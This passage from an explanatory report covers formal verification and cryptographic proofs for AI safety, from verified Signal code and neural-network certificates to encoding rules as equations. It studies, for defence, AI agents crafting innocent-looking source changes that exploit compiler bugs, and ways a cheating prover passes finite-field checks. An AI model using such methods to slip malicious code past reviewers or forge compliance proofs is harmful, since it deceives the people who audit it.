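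Lim and colleagues propose a different kind of harness, which treats its input as a list of instructions, for example to open a stream, read 40 bytes, read 40 more and close it. The harness allows every order of calls that the library's rules permit and excludes misuse, such as reading from a closed stream. A no-crash proof would then cover every program that uses the library correctly. They had AI agents build such harnesses for 29 libraries, checked the results by hand and published them as a challenge, because the proofs are harder. The prover has to reason about call sequences of any length and about the state the library keeps between calls.

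Many bugs never cause a crash. If the programmer of `is_approved` had swapped the 1 and the 0, the function would run without crashing but admit everyone who is not on the list. Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026) deals with such errors, in which software breaks the implicit rules for how it should work. Automatic tools rarely notice them. The researchers tried four ways of finding them with language models, and the simplest worked best, but such a search cannot show that no logic bugs remain. A harness can sometimes help by testing for more than crashes. Some harnesses compress a file, decompress it and fail if the result differs from the original. A proof about one of these also establishes that decompression restores the original file.

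### Signal's messaging code

Google DeepMind took on a more demanding specification in November 2026. Its system, AlphaProof Code, uses AI agents to write Lean proofs about compiled programs. Kohli and Chaudhuri (2026) report in *Formal Verification of Signal’s Protocol with Gemini* that it verified the core cryptographic protections of the messaging app Signal down to the machine instructions. Proving that a messaging app never crashes would not be enough, because it could still send every message unencrypted.

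EconoTimes' *Google DeepMind Uses AlphaProof Code to Verify a Compiled Signal Harness* (2026) describes proofs about a small command-line program that uses Signal's code library and was compiled for the 64-bit Arm processors found in most phones. The proofs cover how two people set up a session and exchange messages. They don't cover key generation, so they would not rule out a fault that made Signal's secret keys easy to guess.

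The theorems about messages cover four properties:

- confidentiality: outsiders cannot read a message;
- authenticity: outsiders cannot forge one;
- forward secrecy: a thief who steals today's keys cannot read earlier messages;
- post-compromise security: after such a theft, the conversation can become secure again once the two phones have exchanged fresh keys.

The proofs of these theorems treat the attacker as an algorithm with realistic computing power and assume that it cannot break the basic cryptographic building blocks, such as the encryption method. If someone found a fast way to break one of them, the theorems would still be valid but would no longer guarantee security.

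The attackers in these proofs have ordinary computers. Against a future attacker with a quantum computer, the researchers proved only that the initial exchange of keys stays secret, and they used a simpler "symbolic" model that assumes perfect cryptography. In this model, the attacker can intercept encrypted messages, copy them and send them to the wrong person, but can't decrypt them without the right key. Such a model is good for finding flaws in how a protocol uses encryption, but it can't reveal weaknesses in the encryption itself.

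Schock (2026) reports in *AlphaProof Code* that human experts decided what the agents should prove and Signal's staff commented on the method. The agents also flagged about 1% of the code for people to examine more closely. The project took four weeks.

Kohli and Chaudhuri put the proof's length at over three million lines, while EconoTimes cites the technical paper for a figure of about 6.5 million, which may include more of the generated code. The length matters little to anyone deciding whether to rely on the result, because Lean checks the whole proof. The roughly 26,000 lines of security definitions and processor model matter more because they must be taken on trust, though a small team could read them.

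The researchers also tested whether their specification was strict enough to catch real mistakes. In test versions of the program, they restored two bugs that Signal had fixed long before. In both cases the system produced a machine-checked proof that the faulty version violated one of the symbolic security theorems. This is good evidence that the definitions are not empty, since a specification that was too weak would have let both bugs through. But two known bugs are too small a sample to show how many unknown kinds of mistake the specification would miss.

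A separate public project, Signal Shot, also aims to verify Signal in Lean. It is run by Lean FRO, the organisation that develops Lean, with Signal and Max Tegmark's Beneficial AI Foundation (Lean FRO, 2026). Signal Shot uses a tool called Aeneas to translate Signal's source code from the programming language Rust into Lean, whereas AlphaProof Code starts from the compiled program. This difference affects what users have to trust.

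### Proving the compiled program

The proof about `is_approved` covers its C code, but a processor cannot run C. A compiler translates the function into machine instructions, such as loading a number from memory, comparing it with another, and jumping back to the top of the loop. If a compiler bug turned `<` into `<=`, the proof about the source would still be valid, but the program that runs would read past the end of the list.

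Compilers contain such bugs, and an attacker can exploit them. *Proving the Wrong Program* (2026) studies the danger for systems that prove cryptographically that a compiled program ran correctly. If the compiler mistranslated the source, the proof can be valid for a program that nobody meant to run. In one experiment, AI agents searched for small changes to source code that keep its meaning the same but trigger a known compiler bug in a way that could lead to an attack. A reviewer who read such a change line by line would have no reason to reject it.

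One remedy is to use a verified compiler such as CompCert. The other is to prove the theorem directly about the compiled program, as Anthropic and DeepMind did. The proof then holds even if the compiler is buggy or malicious, because it covers the instructions the compiler produced.

To reason about those instructions, the prover needs a mathematical model of the processor. The model defines how each instruction changes the machine's state, meaning the contents of its memory and registers (the small stores that hold the numbers the processor is working on). An addition instruction, for example, puts the sum of two registers into a third and moves on to the next instruction. Running a program is a chain of such steps, and loops need invariants as they do in C. The invariant for `is_approved` would refer to the register that holds `i`.

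The compiler therefore no longer has to be trusted, but the models of the processor and the operating system do. This is usually a good trade, because the major compilers have millions of lines of code, while a processor model can be quite short. Leip (2026), in *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification*, gives this as a main reason for working on compiled programs, and adds that one framework can then handle programs in many languages. Leip's team proved a theorem about a complete Linux program for x86, the kind of processor in most servers, and believes this is the first published proof of its kind. x86 is considerably harder to model than the less common RISC-V, which helps explain why Anthropic and Theorem began with RISC-V.

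The model must still match how real chips and Linux behave. If it defines an instruction wrongly, the proof does not establish how the software will behave on a real chip.

Some projects prove theorems about a translated copy of a program. In *Formalizing CPython*, Andrews and Zhang (2026) had Claude translate parts of CPython, the program that runs most Python code, line by line into Lean. They tested each piece against the real Python on tens of thousands of inputs and had a second AI agent review it. The work led to 418 bug reports, about 55 of them for faults that could crash Python or corrupt memory. The method is effective at finding bugs, but the tests and review are the only evidence that the theorems apply to the program people run.

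| Work | What the theorems are about | What users must trust, besides the proof checker |
|---|---|---|
| seL4's original proof | C code | The compiler, the processor and some low-level code |
| *Scaling Verification of Cryptographic Software with Aeneas, Rust, and Lean* | A Lean translation of Rust code | The translation tool, the Rust compiler and the processor |
| Andrews and Zhang | A Lean copy of parts of CPython | That the copy matches the original, as well as the compiler and the processor |
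| Anthropic and Theorem | A compiled RISC-V program | The models of RISC-V and Linux, and the real hardware and operating system |
| AlphaProof Code | A compiled Arm program | The processor model, the security definitions, the cryptographic assumptions and the real hardware |

### Servers, access controls and audit tools

Keystone, the ARIA-funded project to verify the software that serves language models, began only recently. Donaldson, one of its leaders, describes it as a way to find out how much of the promise of formal methods is achievable in practice.

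Serving software runs a trained model to produce replies, a process called inference. Its specification is unusually clean because a programmer can state exactly what the correct output is, which nobody can do for most programs, such as a word processor. The model is a fixed series of multiplications, additions and other simple operations, so the weights w, the prompt p and the random numbers s used to choose among likely words together determine the reply, f(w, p, s). A programmer can write a slow, plain program for f in a few hundred lines.

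Real serving software is far more complicated because it has to be fast. It processes many customers' prompts together, splits the work among several chips and reuses intermediate results. None of this is meant to change the answer, so the specification can be very short: for every request, the server's reply equals f(w, p, s).

A proof of this would also remove most of the concern about leaks between customers, because other people's prompts are not among the inputs of f and so cannot affect the reply. A customer might still learn something about the server's other work from how long replies take, and the specification would need a separate rule to prevent that. It would also need a rule that every request eventually gets an answer, because otherwise a server that never replied would satisfy the specification.

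Rounding makes the specification harder to write. Computers store numbers with limited precision, so the order of a calculation can change the result. In common 32-bit arithmetic, adding 1 to 100,000,000 and then subtracting 100,000,000 gives 0, while doing the subtraction first gives 1. Fast servers often change the order of their additions depending on how many prompts they are handling. The specification must therefore either fix the order, which may slow the server, or allow small differences. If it allows them, other customers' prompts can slightly influence the reply, and even a tiny difference can change which of two almost equally likely words is chosen.

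The other difficulty is that models run on GPUs, where thousands of threads work at once, and the Anthropic and Theorem proofs cover only one thread. A typical GPU bug is a data race, in which two threads use the same place in memory without coordinating and at least one of them writes to it, so the result depends on which gets there first. Donaldson spent years on GPUVerify, a tool that tries to prove GPU programs free of data races, and chose that one narrow property because proving arbitrary ones looked too hard to automate. Fonseca's *Full-stack verification is the new trend* describes a newer effort by the company SF-Tensor, which is defining Nvidia's PTX language in Lean to prove GPU programs correct. But Nvidia's own software translates PTX into the machine instructions that the chip runs, so that translator would stay in the trusted base.

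Amazon Web Services already uses a formally verified program to decide whether to grant a request access to a resource. An AI company could use a similar program for its own access controls. According to Donaldson, Amazon's engineers found that the proofs broke more easily as the code grew, which eventually delayed new releases. A company in a hurry to release a model would be tempted to skip the proof. AI agents that can repair proofs quickly would reduce that temptation.

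Auditors could use verified tools of their own. Software that opens files from a company under investigation handles untrusted input, and a malicious file could exploit a memory-safety error to take over the auditor's computer. The no-crash theorems address this danger. A program that logs who used a model could come with a theorem that, whatever anyone asks it to do, it only adds entries to the end of the log and leaves the earlier ones unchanged. The code in *Scaling Verification of Cryptographic Software with Aeneas, Rust, and Lean* includes SHA-3, a hash function that could be used for commitments.

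A regulator who wants to rely on any of these theorems still needs evidence that the company's machines are running the verified file.

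## Can safety be proved for a neural network and its effects on the world?

A proof that a server runs an AI model exactly as its weights prescribe does not establish that the model's replies are safe, because the proof holds whatever the weights are. Verifying the model itself is much harder than verifying an ordinary program. A programmer writes each line of `is_approved` for a reason, and that reason suggests the loop invariant. But training sets a neural network's weights automatically, and nobody knows what most of them are for.

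A proof that a delivery drone will never hit a person needs two parts. The first must show that the drone's neural network, which turns camera images into motor commands, gives the command to brake for every image of a certain kind. The second is about the world, and must show that the camera produces such an image whenever a person is in the way and that the drone then stops in time. Researchers can already prove theorems about small networks, but theorems about the world also require a mathematical model of cameras, people, motors and wind.

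### Bounds on a network's output

A neural network consists of many simple units called neurons, arranged in layers. A typical neuron multiplies each input by a weight, adds up the results and applies a simple function to the sum. A common choice is ReLU, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative numbers with zero.

Take a neuron that computes ReLU(2a − b), and suppose that a is between 0.4 and 0.6 and b is between 0.1 and 0.3.

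1. 2a is between 0.8 and 1.2.
2. 2a − b is smallest when a is small and b is large, which gives 0.8 − 0.3 = 0.5. It is largest in the opposite case, which gives 1.2 − 0.1 = 1.1.
3. Both numbers are positive, so ReLU leaves them alone, and the output is between 0.5 and 1.1.

This short calculation covers infinitely many inputs. If the specification is that the output never exceeds 1.2, the neuron provably meets it. *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism* (Vorobyov and Ilyushin, 2026) gives the same rule for a whole layer. The lower bound combines positive weights with the smallest inputs and negative weights with the largest, and the upper bound does the reverse. The results become the input ranges for the next layer.

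The interval method can give ranges that are too wide when neurons share inputs. Suppose a second neuron computes ReLU(2a + b), whose output is between 0.9 and 1.5, and the next layer subtracts the first neuron's output from the second's. The a's cancel, so the true answer is always 2b, which is between 0.2 and 0.6. The interval method uses only the two neurons' output ranges and gets −0.2 to 1.0, three times the true width. The lower end combines the first neuron's largest output, which requires a = 0.6, with the second's smallest, which requires a = 0.4, so no input can produce it. The network meets a specification that the result must be positive, but this method cannot prove that it does.

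Each additional layer can add more of these impossible combinations. Vorobyov and Ilyushin measured the effect by using plain intervals for some steps of a more precise calculation. The bounds moved by up to about 6 in a network with four layers of 256 neurons, and by almost 800 in one with six.

More precise methods express the bounds as formulas in the original inputs, so the a's in the example cancel as they should. These methods still lose precision at neurons where the input to ReLU could be either positive or negative, because no straight line fits the bend at zero. The tool can then analyse the two cases separately, but with 50 such neurons there may be 2⁵⁰ combinations, or about a million billion. As Vorobyov and Ilyushin explain, checking ReLU networks in this way is NP-complete, which means it belongs to a large family of problems for which nobody knows a method that is always fast.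 Verification tools therefore work within a time limit and may stop without an answer.

### What a robustness certificate covers

Most of this research is about image classifiers, and the usual specification is *local robustness*. For an image that the network labels correctly, the theorem is that the label stays the same for every image that differs from it by at most ε in each colour value. Colour values usually run from 0 to 255, and ε is typically 2. Even a tiny image of 32 by 32 pixels has 3,072 colour values, so the theorem covers up to 5³⁰⁷² variations of it, a number with more than 2,100 digits.

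*The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports the results of the annual competition for these tools. The winner, α,β-CROWN, solved 3,164 of the 3,373 problems in the main track. Of those it solved, it proved the property in 1,982 and found a counterexample in 1,182.

The same report includes results for networks trained specifically to be easy to certify. One of them labelled 83.5% of test images correctly, and α,β-CROWN proved robustness at 2 steps for 66.0%. It reached its limit of 1,000 seconds per image on another 6.6%. A wider version was more accurate, at 85.4%, but had fewer certified images (60.3%) and more than twice as many timeouts. At 8 steps, a change people can still barely notice, the standard version labelled 57.2% of images correctly and had 35.5% certified. Networks trained without regard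 to certification label well over 95% of the same images correctly, so a developer who wants certificates gives up a lot of accuracy.

Each certificate covers only images very similar to one original. The drone's network could be robust around ten thousand test photographs and still fail on a street that looks like none of them. Small changes in colour also poorly represent what happens to a real camera. One set of problems in the competition deals with camera movement instead, but the movements are about a hundredth of a millimetre.

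Some specifications cover much more than neighbourhoods. ACAS Xu is a set of 45 small networks that advise pilots how to turn to avoid a collision, based on five numbers such as the distance and speed of the other aircraft. Its specifications apply to whole ranges of those numbers, including situations that nobody has tested. Some proofs took days when researchers first verified these networks, while the 2026 competition allowed 116 seconds for each proof.

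Proofs are harder when the input is text. A set of competition problems called safeNLP concerns a small network that recognises when someone asks a chatbot whether it is human, a question that EU law requires chatbots to answer honestly. A much larger language model first turns each sentence into a list of numbers, and the theorem is only about the small network that takes the list as input. It covers inputs inside a box around the numbers for several known rephrasings of a question. An unusual wording of the question may fall outside the box.

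### How large are the networks?

The competition's networks range from about 100 parameters (weights and similar numbers) to 138 million. The largest is VGG-16, an image classifier from 2014. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) describes problems for VGG-16 in which the changes range from one pixel to the whole image. The organisers set these problems, but that does not show that any tool proved robustness for changes to the whole image.

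Besides their size, today's language models are hard to verify because they are transformers, a design with more complicated operations than multiplication and ReLU. The proposers of the competition's two vision transformers kept them to about 70,000 parameters so that they could be verified. Kaulen and colleagues put the two models' accuracy at about 60%.

The tools are becoming faster and more precise. *Fast and Scalable Abstract Interpretation for Deep Neural Networks* (2026) describes Scepter, a system that calculates bounds faster and was tested on networks with up to millions of neurons. In *Parameterized Abstract Interpretation for Transformer Verification*, Huang, Wei and colleagues (2026) found tighter bounds for transformers, and the advantage grew with the number of layers.

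No one seems to have got further with a complete language model than GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019. *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) calculated certificates for the version with 124 million parameters. Many of these concern attention, the mechanism that determines how much each earlier word influences a transformer's next step. On a version with 355 million parameters, the method certified 41% of cases and took about 45 minutes for each.

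These certificates cover very little. A language model turns each word or piece of a word into a list of numbers, and Zhang and colleagues considered small changes to those numbers. By their calibration, typical changes reached only 3–7% of the way to the nearest different word, so the certificates do not cover replacing even one word. The results for the whole network also rely on an error estimated from samples, plus a safety margin, whereas a full proof would need a guaranteed limit on that error.

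In *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, Ladner and Althoff (2026) verified larger language models, with up to about 2 billion parameters, one layer at a time because their tools could not yet handle a full model. The model in Anthropic's FlashProve example has 400 billion parameters, more than a thousand times as many as the larger GPT-2.

| Network | Parameters | What the tools try to prove | What the theorem leaves out |
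|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu collision advice | 13,000 each | The advice obeys set rules across whole ranges of distance, speed and angle | Faulty sensors and pilots who ignore the advice |
| safeNLP sentence classifier | 4,000 | Every point in a box of numbers gets the same label | The language model that produces the numbers |
| Competition vision transformers | About 70,000 | The label survives tiny changes in colour | Images unlike the test images |
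| VGG-16 | 138 million | The label survives changes to one pixel, or to many | Images unlike the test images |
| GPT-2 | 124 million | Attention and output stay stable under tiny changes to the input numbers | Every real change of wording |

Verification tools also make mistakes. Ladner and colleagues count 94 answers that were wrong or lacked a required counterexample from NeuralSAT, which came fourth in the competition, and one from the winner. Vibecheck, which its developers built in two months with the coding tool Claude Code, came second and is not listed among the tools with errors. Most of the tools give a verdict without a proof that a separate checker could examine, though the organisers name such proofs as a long-term goal.

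### Compact proofs

Another approach, unlike the methods so far, depends on understanding why a network works. It starts from mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to work out what algorithm a network has learned. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) describes how researchers turn their explanation into a proof by writing a program that takes the weights and calculates a guaranteed minimum for the network's accuracy. A good explanation should give a high minimum with little computing. Researchers call the result a compact proof.

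Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) tried this on 151 tiny transformers in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*. Each transformer had about 8,300 parameters and had to output the largest of four whole numbers between 0 and 63. There are 64⁴ possible inputs, or about 17 million, so a computer can try them all. Their average accuracy was 99.92%.

The researchers found that the networks all work in much the same way. They give more attention to larger numbers and then copy the number that gets the most attention. On average, a number gets about 3.4 times as much attention as the number just below it. The order of the numbers hardly matters. With this explanation, a proof can check inputs that contain at most three different numbers and then derive a limit on how often the network fails on the rest.

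| Method | Calculations needed | Guaranteed accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Try every input | About 140 trillion | 99.92% |
| Check only inputs with up to three different numbers | About 34 million | 95.3% |
| Use more of the explanation | About 2 million | 70.2% |

The middle method takes about four million times less computation than trying every input, and the accuracy it guarantees is less than five percentage points lower. The drop is much larger for the method that takes the least computation, although the networks themselves are equally accurate in all three cases. Some variants that treated the unexplained parts more crudely could guarantee an accuracy of only 0.0003%, which is too low to be useful.

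Gross and colleagues trace the problem to small errors that add up. No explanation accounts for everything in a network, and a proof must cover the worst case for whatever remains unexplained. Suppose 100 parts each have an unexplained effect of at most 0.01. If the effects are random and independent, most will cancel, and the total will usually be around 0.1 or less. Unless their independence can be proved, the proof must allow for a total of 1. A large language model has vastly more than 100 parts.

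Trying every input is not a feasible alternative, because a vocabulary of 50,000 words and word pieces allows about 10⁴⁷ prompts that are just ten pieces long.

At least one prominent advocate of formal methods has given up on proofs about neural networks because of the resources they require. The advocate regards the compact-proofs work as roughly a negative result, because even the less demanding proofs took substantial resources for a toy task, and similar proofs about a leading model would take far too many. The advocate now calls applying formal methods to "the learned component itself" a nonstarter, and prefers to verify the software around it. This judgement is about resources and timing, and a better explanation of how large networks work could change it.

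Even if proofs took less computation, the method of Gross and colleagues would still need a formula that scores each output. Everyone agrees on the right answer when a model's task is to find the largest of four numbers, but nobody has a formula for whether a chatbot's medical advice is safe.

### Hard or impossible?

Some critics believe that mathematics rules out proofs of AI safety altogether. They often cite Rice's theorem, published in 1953. According to the theorem, if some programs behave in a certain way and others don't, no algorithm can correctly decide for *every* program whether it behaves that way.

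Suppose a perfect checker could decide whether any program will ever delete its user's files. For any program P that doesn't delete the files, we could write a new program that runs P and then deletes them. The new program deletes the files exactly when P finishes, so the checker could tell us whether P will ever finish. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no algorithm can do that for all programs, so the checker can't exist.

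The theorem still allows proofs about particular programs, such as the one about `is_approved`. It also allows a cautious checker that returns either "safe" or "don't know". A regulator could accept only programs that the checker marks "safe". Some harmless programs would fail, and their developers would have to rewrite them in a form that is easier to verify. This is often a reasonable requirement for AI-written code, because the AI system can try again.

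Rice's theorem does not apply to a fixed ReLU network with a limited range of inputs. The network performs a fixed number of steps, so a tool that splits every uncertain neuron into two cases will eventually finish, though it might take longer than anyone can wait.

The theorem does matter for an AI agent that can write and run any program and store as much data as it likes. Any tool that checks whether the programs such an agent might write are safe will misclassify some of them or fail to give an answer. The agent's developer can respond by restricting what the programs may do, for example by blocking access to files.

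Young (2025), in *On the Computational, Informational, and Physical Foundations for AI Safety*, reports a milder result, that even simplified versions of the problem of a system checking the meaning of its own outputs are NP-complete. This concerns the worst case, and the competition tools regularly solve problems from an NP-complete family, though usually for small networks.

### From an abstract program to a physical machine

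Even a perfect theorem about the drone's network would leave open whether the drone avoids people. In 1988 the philosopher James Fetzer published a general argument for this kind of doubt, in an article called *Program Verification: The Very Idea*. It goes roughly like this:

1. A proof establishes what follows from stated rules.
2. An abstract machine follows its rules by definition, so people can prove what a program does on it.
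3. A physical machine is made of metal and silicon. Only observation can tell us whether it behaves as the rules describe, and observation never gives complete certainty.
4. So no proof can guarantee what will happen when a physical machine runs a program.

The conclusion is correct, and it matters when advocates describe a physical device as "provably safe". People who verify software accept it when they list the processor as part of the trusted base. But the argument rules out only certainty. Engineers have good reasons to calculate the loads on a bridge even though they can't prove it will stand.

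A conditional proof can be very useful. If engineers prove that the drone won't hit anyone as long as certain assumptions hold, the chance of a collision is no greater than the chance that at least one assumption is false. They can then spend their time testing the assumptions.

Fetzer's argument applies equally to every physical thing, so it doesn't help us decide which assumptions to trust. That depends on how good the model is in each case. A model of a processor is easier to trust than a model of a virus, because the processor's designers built it to match its manual and millions of copies run every day. Nobody designed the virus to match a model, and its effects depend on the bodies it infects.

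### Missing models and missing data

Dickson, whose critique prompted Omohundro's comment on approved lists for DNA machines, argues that the models are nowhere near good enough for the most serious AI threats. Dickson points out that no DNA machine or drone comes with a proof of safety today. Such proofs would be extremely valuable, so people would probably have produced some already if it were practical.

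According to the argument about DNA, proving that a new sequence is harmless requires a model that predicts what it does in the human body. Dickson thinks that precisely predicting the effects of a new virus would require simulating the virus and the body over several years. In 2022, simulating a single very simple cell for 20 minutes was at the limit of what researchers could do. A human body has about 36 trillion cells, most of them much more complicated.

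Even a perfect model would need data on the body's initial state. Dickson gives the example of a project in which researchers spent years mapping about a millionth of a human brain in detail, producing 1.4 petabytes of data. At that rate, mapping one person's whole brain would produce about 1.4 million petabytes.

For drones, Dickson compares the plan with existing practice in driverless cars and spacecraft. Engineers used a formal tool to check the software that landed the Perseverance rover on Mars in 2021. The check did not cover parachutes, rocks or broken circuits. By one estimate Dickson cites, software accounts for about a fifth of the risk that a Mars mission fails, so even perfect software would leave most of the risk.

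*Formal methods for safety-critical machine learning* (Newcomb and Ochoa, 2026) reviews 46 studies published between 2020 and mid-2025. It lists limited real-world validation and difficulty handling large models among the field's persistent gaps.

Dickson expects AI to help with proofs much more than with models and measurements. His prediction about proofs has held up well, but the rest is harder to judge because better AI could also speed up biology. Somebody would still have to measure what is in a particular person's blood, since an AI system cannot work that out from theory alone.

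### Cautious models, narrow tasks and checkable designs

Defenders of proof reply that safety rarely requires an exact prediction. The world model can be deliberately pessimistic, as Dalrymple and colleagues recommend. The drone shows how this works. Suppose it flies at no more than 10 metres per second, takes at most 0.2 seconds to react, and slows down by at least 4 metres per second every second. Its stopping distance is then at most

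10 × 0.2 + 10² ÷ (2 × 4) = 2 + 12.5 = 14.5 metres.

A drone that brakes whenever it detects something within 15 metres can be proved not to hit a stationary object, provided it brakes hard enough. The proof doesn't require calculating how air moves around the propellers. It covers any wind or worn part that still allows enough braking, and engineers can test whether that assumption is realistic.

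The proof holds only if the drone detects the object, which brings back the problem of cameras and neural networks. A person walking towards the drone at 1.5 metres per second adds about 4 metres, so the limit would have to rise to 19 metres. The proof does not cover someone who steps out from behind a wall 5 metres away. Covering that person would require the drone to fly much more slowly near walls, and in a crowded street it might hardly move.

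A pessimistic model is not useful when people know too little. Biologists often cannot rule out that an unfamiliar DNA sequence is dangerous, so a cautious model would list serious harm as a possible effect of almost every new sequence, and the machine would make almost none of them. The interval method has the same weakness, because its bounds are always correct but can become too wide to prove anything.

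Another reply is that Dickson attacks a broader proposal than the one actually made. One commenter points out that the DNA proposals included machines that provably cannot make *certain* pathogens. Such a machine only has to look sequences up, as with an approved list. But somebody could order two harmless-looking halves of a listed sequence and join them later, and the theorem would still be true because the machine never made the whole sequence.

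Proof is more promising for narrow tasks with known physics. Kaulen and colleagues describe a competition problem in which a neural network with 275 parameters steers a simulated quadrotor (a four-propeller drone). The aim is to prove that the drone settles into stable flight from any starting point in a certain region. The proof uses a second function that measures how far the drone is from stable flight, and shows that its value always decreases.

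Even here, the proof is about a simplified drone that moves in only two dimensions, with a small neural network approximating the laws of motion to make the calculation easier. Before relying on the result, an engineer would have to find out how far this model differs from a real drone and leave enough margin for the difference.

A system could also keep track of where its own model is reliable. In *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably*, Delgrange (2026) observes that current methods for verifying an AI agent while it learns need an accurate model in advance, need exact knowledge of how the environment behaves, or do not work for large problems. Delgrange proposes agents that learn a world model in a form a verifier can analyse, and continually compare that model with their experience.

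In Delgrange's example, a delivery robot has learned its way around a warehouse mainly from the central corridor. It finds a shortcut that looks fast and that its model predicts is safe. But the robot has rarely been there and has never encountered the forklifts that use it. The verifier should mark the route as uncertified until the robot has collected more data. This is a research plan, and one difficulty is deciding how much data is enough. Several weeks of observations could easily miss a forklift that comes through once a month.

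Designers can sometimes avoid the need for a good model of the software. Young proposes safety limits that the hardware enforces physically, whatever state the software is in. For example, a drone could be tethered by a 30-metre cable. No command from the network can make the drone fly further than the cable allows, so the safety argument depends on the strength of the cable and on keeping people out of the area the drone can reach. The cable also rules out uses that need a longer range, such as delivering parcels across town.

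The problem is harder to design around for chatbots. Dickson asks what it would take to prove that a chatbot's reply will not mislead anyone. The effect depends on who reads the reply, where they repost it and what they already believe, and even a genuine photograph can mislead people when somebody removes its context. Young argues that any specification of an ambiguous idea such as "harm" will be incomplete. If the specification made cautious assumptions about readers, the chatbot could say almost nothing. A company could restrict the chatbot to a list of expert-approved answers and prove that it never says anything else, but the company would no longer need a large language model to write the answers, and users would lose most of what they wanted from the chatbot.

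## How can cryptography show that a rule was followed?

Many of the rules that organisations set for AI systems are exact, even though nobody has an exact definition of harmless advice. For example, a company might let an AI agent pay its bills as long as the money goes to an approved vendor and the amount matches an invoice. Formal verification could prove that a payment program always follows this rule. Cryptography can instead provide evidence that a particular payment followed it, whatever program or AI system proposed the payment, and can do so without revealing the company's records.

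Cryptographic proof systems check equations, so software must first translate the rule into arithmetic.

### From a rule to an equation

*Cryptographic certificates of validity for trustworthy AI* (Gabbay, 2026) gives a short translation that turns a true statement into 0 and a false one into a positive number.

| Statement | Arithmetic | Why it works |
|---|---|---|
| s = t | (s − t)² | A square is never negative, and it is 0 only if s and t are equal |
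| A and B | A + B | If neither number is negative, the sum is 0 only when both are 0 |
| A or B | A × B | A product is 0 when at least one factor is 0 |
| Every row of a table satisfies A | The sum of A over all rows | This is a long "and" |

Suppose the approved vendors are numbers 7 and 12, and the invoice is for 400. A payment of a to vendor v must satisfy "v = 7 or v = 12, and a = 400". The translation is

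(v − 7)² × (v − 12)² + (a − 400)².

- Paying 400 to vendor 12 gives 25 × 0 + 0 = 0, so the payment follows the rule.
- Paying 400 to vendor 9 gives 4 × 9 + 0 = 36, so it breaks the rule.
- Paying 390 to vendor 12 gives 25 × 0 + 100 = 100, which also breaks it.

Only the difference between zero and nonzero matters. The second payment is no less of a violation than the third.

Rules can also involve calculations with many steps. The prover then writes the steps into a table, and the equations check that each row follows from an earlier one. Gabbay's example is a table of powers, where the prover wants to show that 2² = 4:

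| Row | a | b | aᵇ | Builds on row |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 0 | 1 | (not needed) |
| 2 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| 3 | 2 | 2 | 4 | 2 |

If the prover submits only the last row, the check fails even though 2² is 4, because the row it builds on is missing. To satisfy the equations, the prover must supply the intermediate steps as well as the answer. A language model also computes its reply in a long series of simple steps, so the same approach works, but the tables are enormous.

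### The trouble with remainders

Gabbay's rule for "and" depends on squares never being negative. That is true of ordinary whole numbers, but most proof systems calculate modulo a prime number p, meaning they divide each result by p and keep only the remainder. The set of possible remainders is called a finite field.

Suppose p = 5 and a rule has two parts, x = 3 and y = 7. A cheater submits x = 4 and y = 9, so the errors are 1 and 2. The sum of their squares is 1² + 2² = 5, which leaves a remainder of 0 when divided by p, so the check passes although both parts are false.

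A bigger prime doesn't solve this on its own. *Sable* (Solberg, 2026) describes a proof system for language models that uses p = 2,130,706,433. For this prime, some number s has a square that leaves remainder p − 1 when divided by p. An error of e in one part and s × e in the other therefore always cancel, and a cheater can easily calculate s. Without a limit on the amount, a payment of 2,130,706,833 would also pass as a payment of 400, because both numbers leave the same remainder.

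Gabbay presents the simple formulas as an explanation and expects practical systems to use other encodings. The back end, the software that turns equations into cryptographic proofs, can avoid false zeros in several ways.

One is to prove that all the numbers are small. If neither error in the example can exceed 30,000, the sum of their squares is at most 1.8 billion. That is less than Sable's prime, so the remainder is 0 only if both errors are 0. Sable proves limits like this for every equation. Language models leave little room below the prime, because a routine step such as adding up 32,768 products of 8-bit numbers can give a total of more than 500 million.

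Another is to combine the errors with random weights. Once the prover has committed to the values, the checker picks a random number r and tests whether e₁ + r × e₂ leaves a remainder of 0 when divided by p. If either error is nonzero, at most one value of r lets a cheating prover pass. With errors of 1 and 2 and p = 5, that value is r = 2, so the prover has a one-in-five chance of passing. With Sable's prime, the chance would be about one in two billion. *VRMaaS* (Liao, Xi and colleagues, 2026) uses random weights to check many matrix multiplications at once.

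Back ends can also work with integers more directly. Gabbay names Zinc as one that does.

### Why one random question can be enough

Now suppose the company wants to show that a million payments matched a million invoices, without handing over either list. It can use the fact that a polynomial of degree d is zero at no more than d values, unless it is zero everywhere. For example, x² − 5x + 6 has degree 2 and is zero only when x is 2 or 3. The same rule holds modulo a prime.

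1. The company finds a polynomial A whose values at 1, 2, …, 1,000,000 are the amounts it paid, and a polynomial B whose values are the amounts on the invoices. Each has a degree of at most 999,999.
2. It commits to both polynomials.
3. The checker picks a random number r from the field.
4. The company reveals A(r) and B(r), with short proofs that these values fit the commitments.
5. The checker accepts if A(r) = B(r).

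If even one payment is wrong, A − B is not the zero polynomial, so it equals zero at no more than 999,999 values of r. The probability that the check misses the error is therefore at most d divided by the size of the field. A checker who looked at one randomly chosen payment would have only a one-in-a-million chance of finding a single wrong one. Encoding the lists as polynomials makes the check more sensitive because a single error changes almost every value the checker might ask for. Practical systems extend this idea to equations that contain products and to sums over whole tables.

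With Sable's prime as the field size, the soundness error of this check would be about 1 in 2,100, which is far too high. Sable therefore draws such random numbers from a larger field with about 2¹²⁴ elements, which reduces the error for a million payments to about 1 in 2 × 10³¹. Solberg puts the soundness error of Sable's complete interactive proof at 2⁻¹⁰³, or about 1 in 10³¹.

The error has to be this small because the checker is usually not present to choose r, so the prover calculates it by hashing the commitments. Anyone can then check the proof later, but a cheater can also change the commitments slightly and try again in private until the hash gives an r that lets a false proof pass. If the chance of that were 1 in 2,100 per try, a computer would succeed almost immediately. Even the one-in-a-million chance left by the 20 rounds with coloured balls would be too high.

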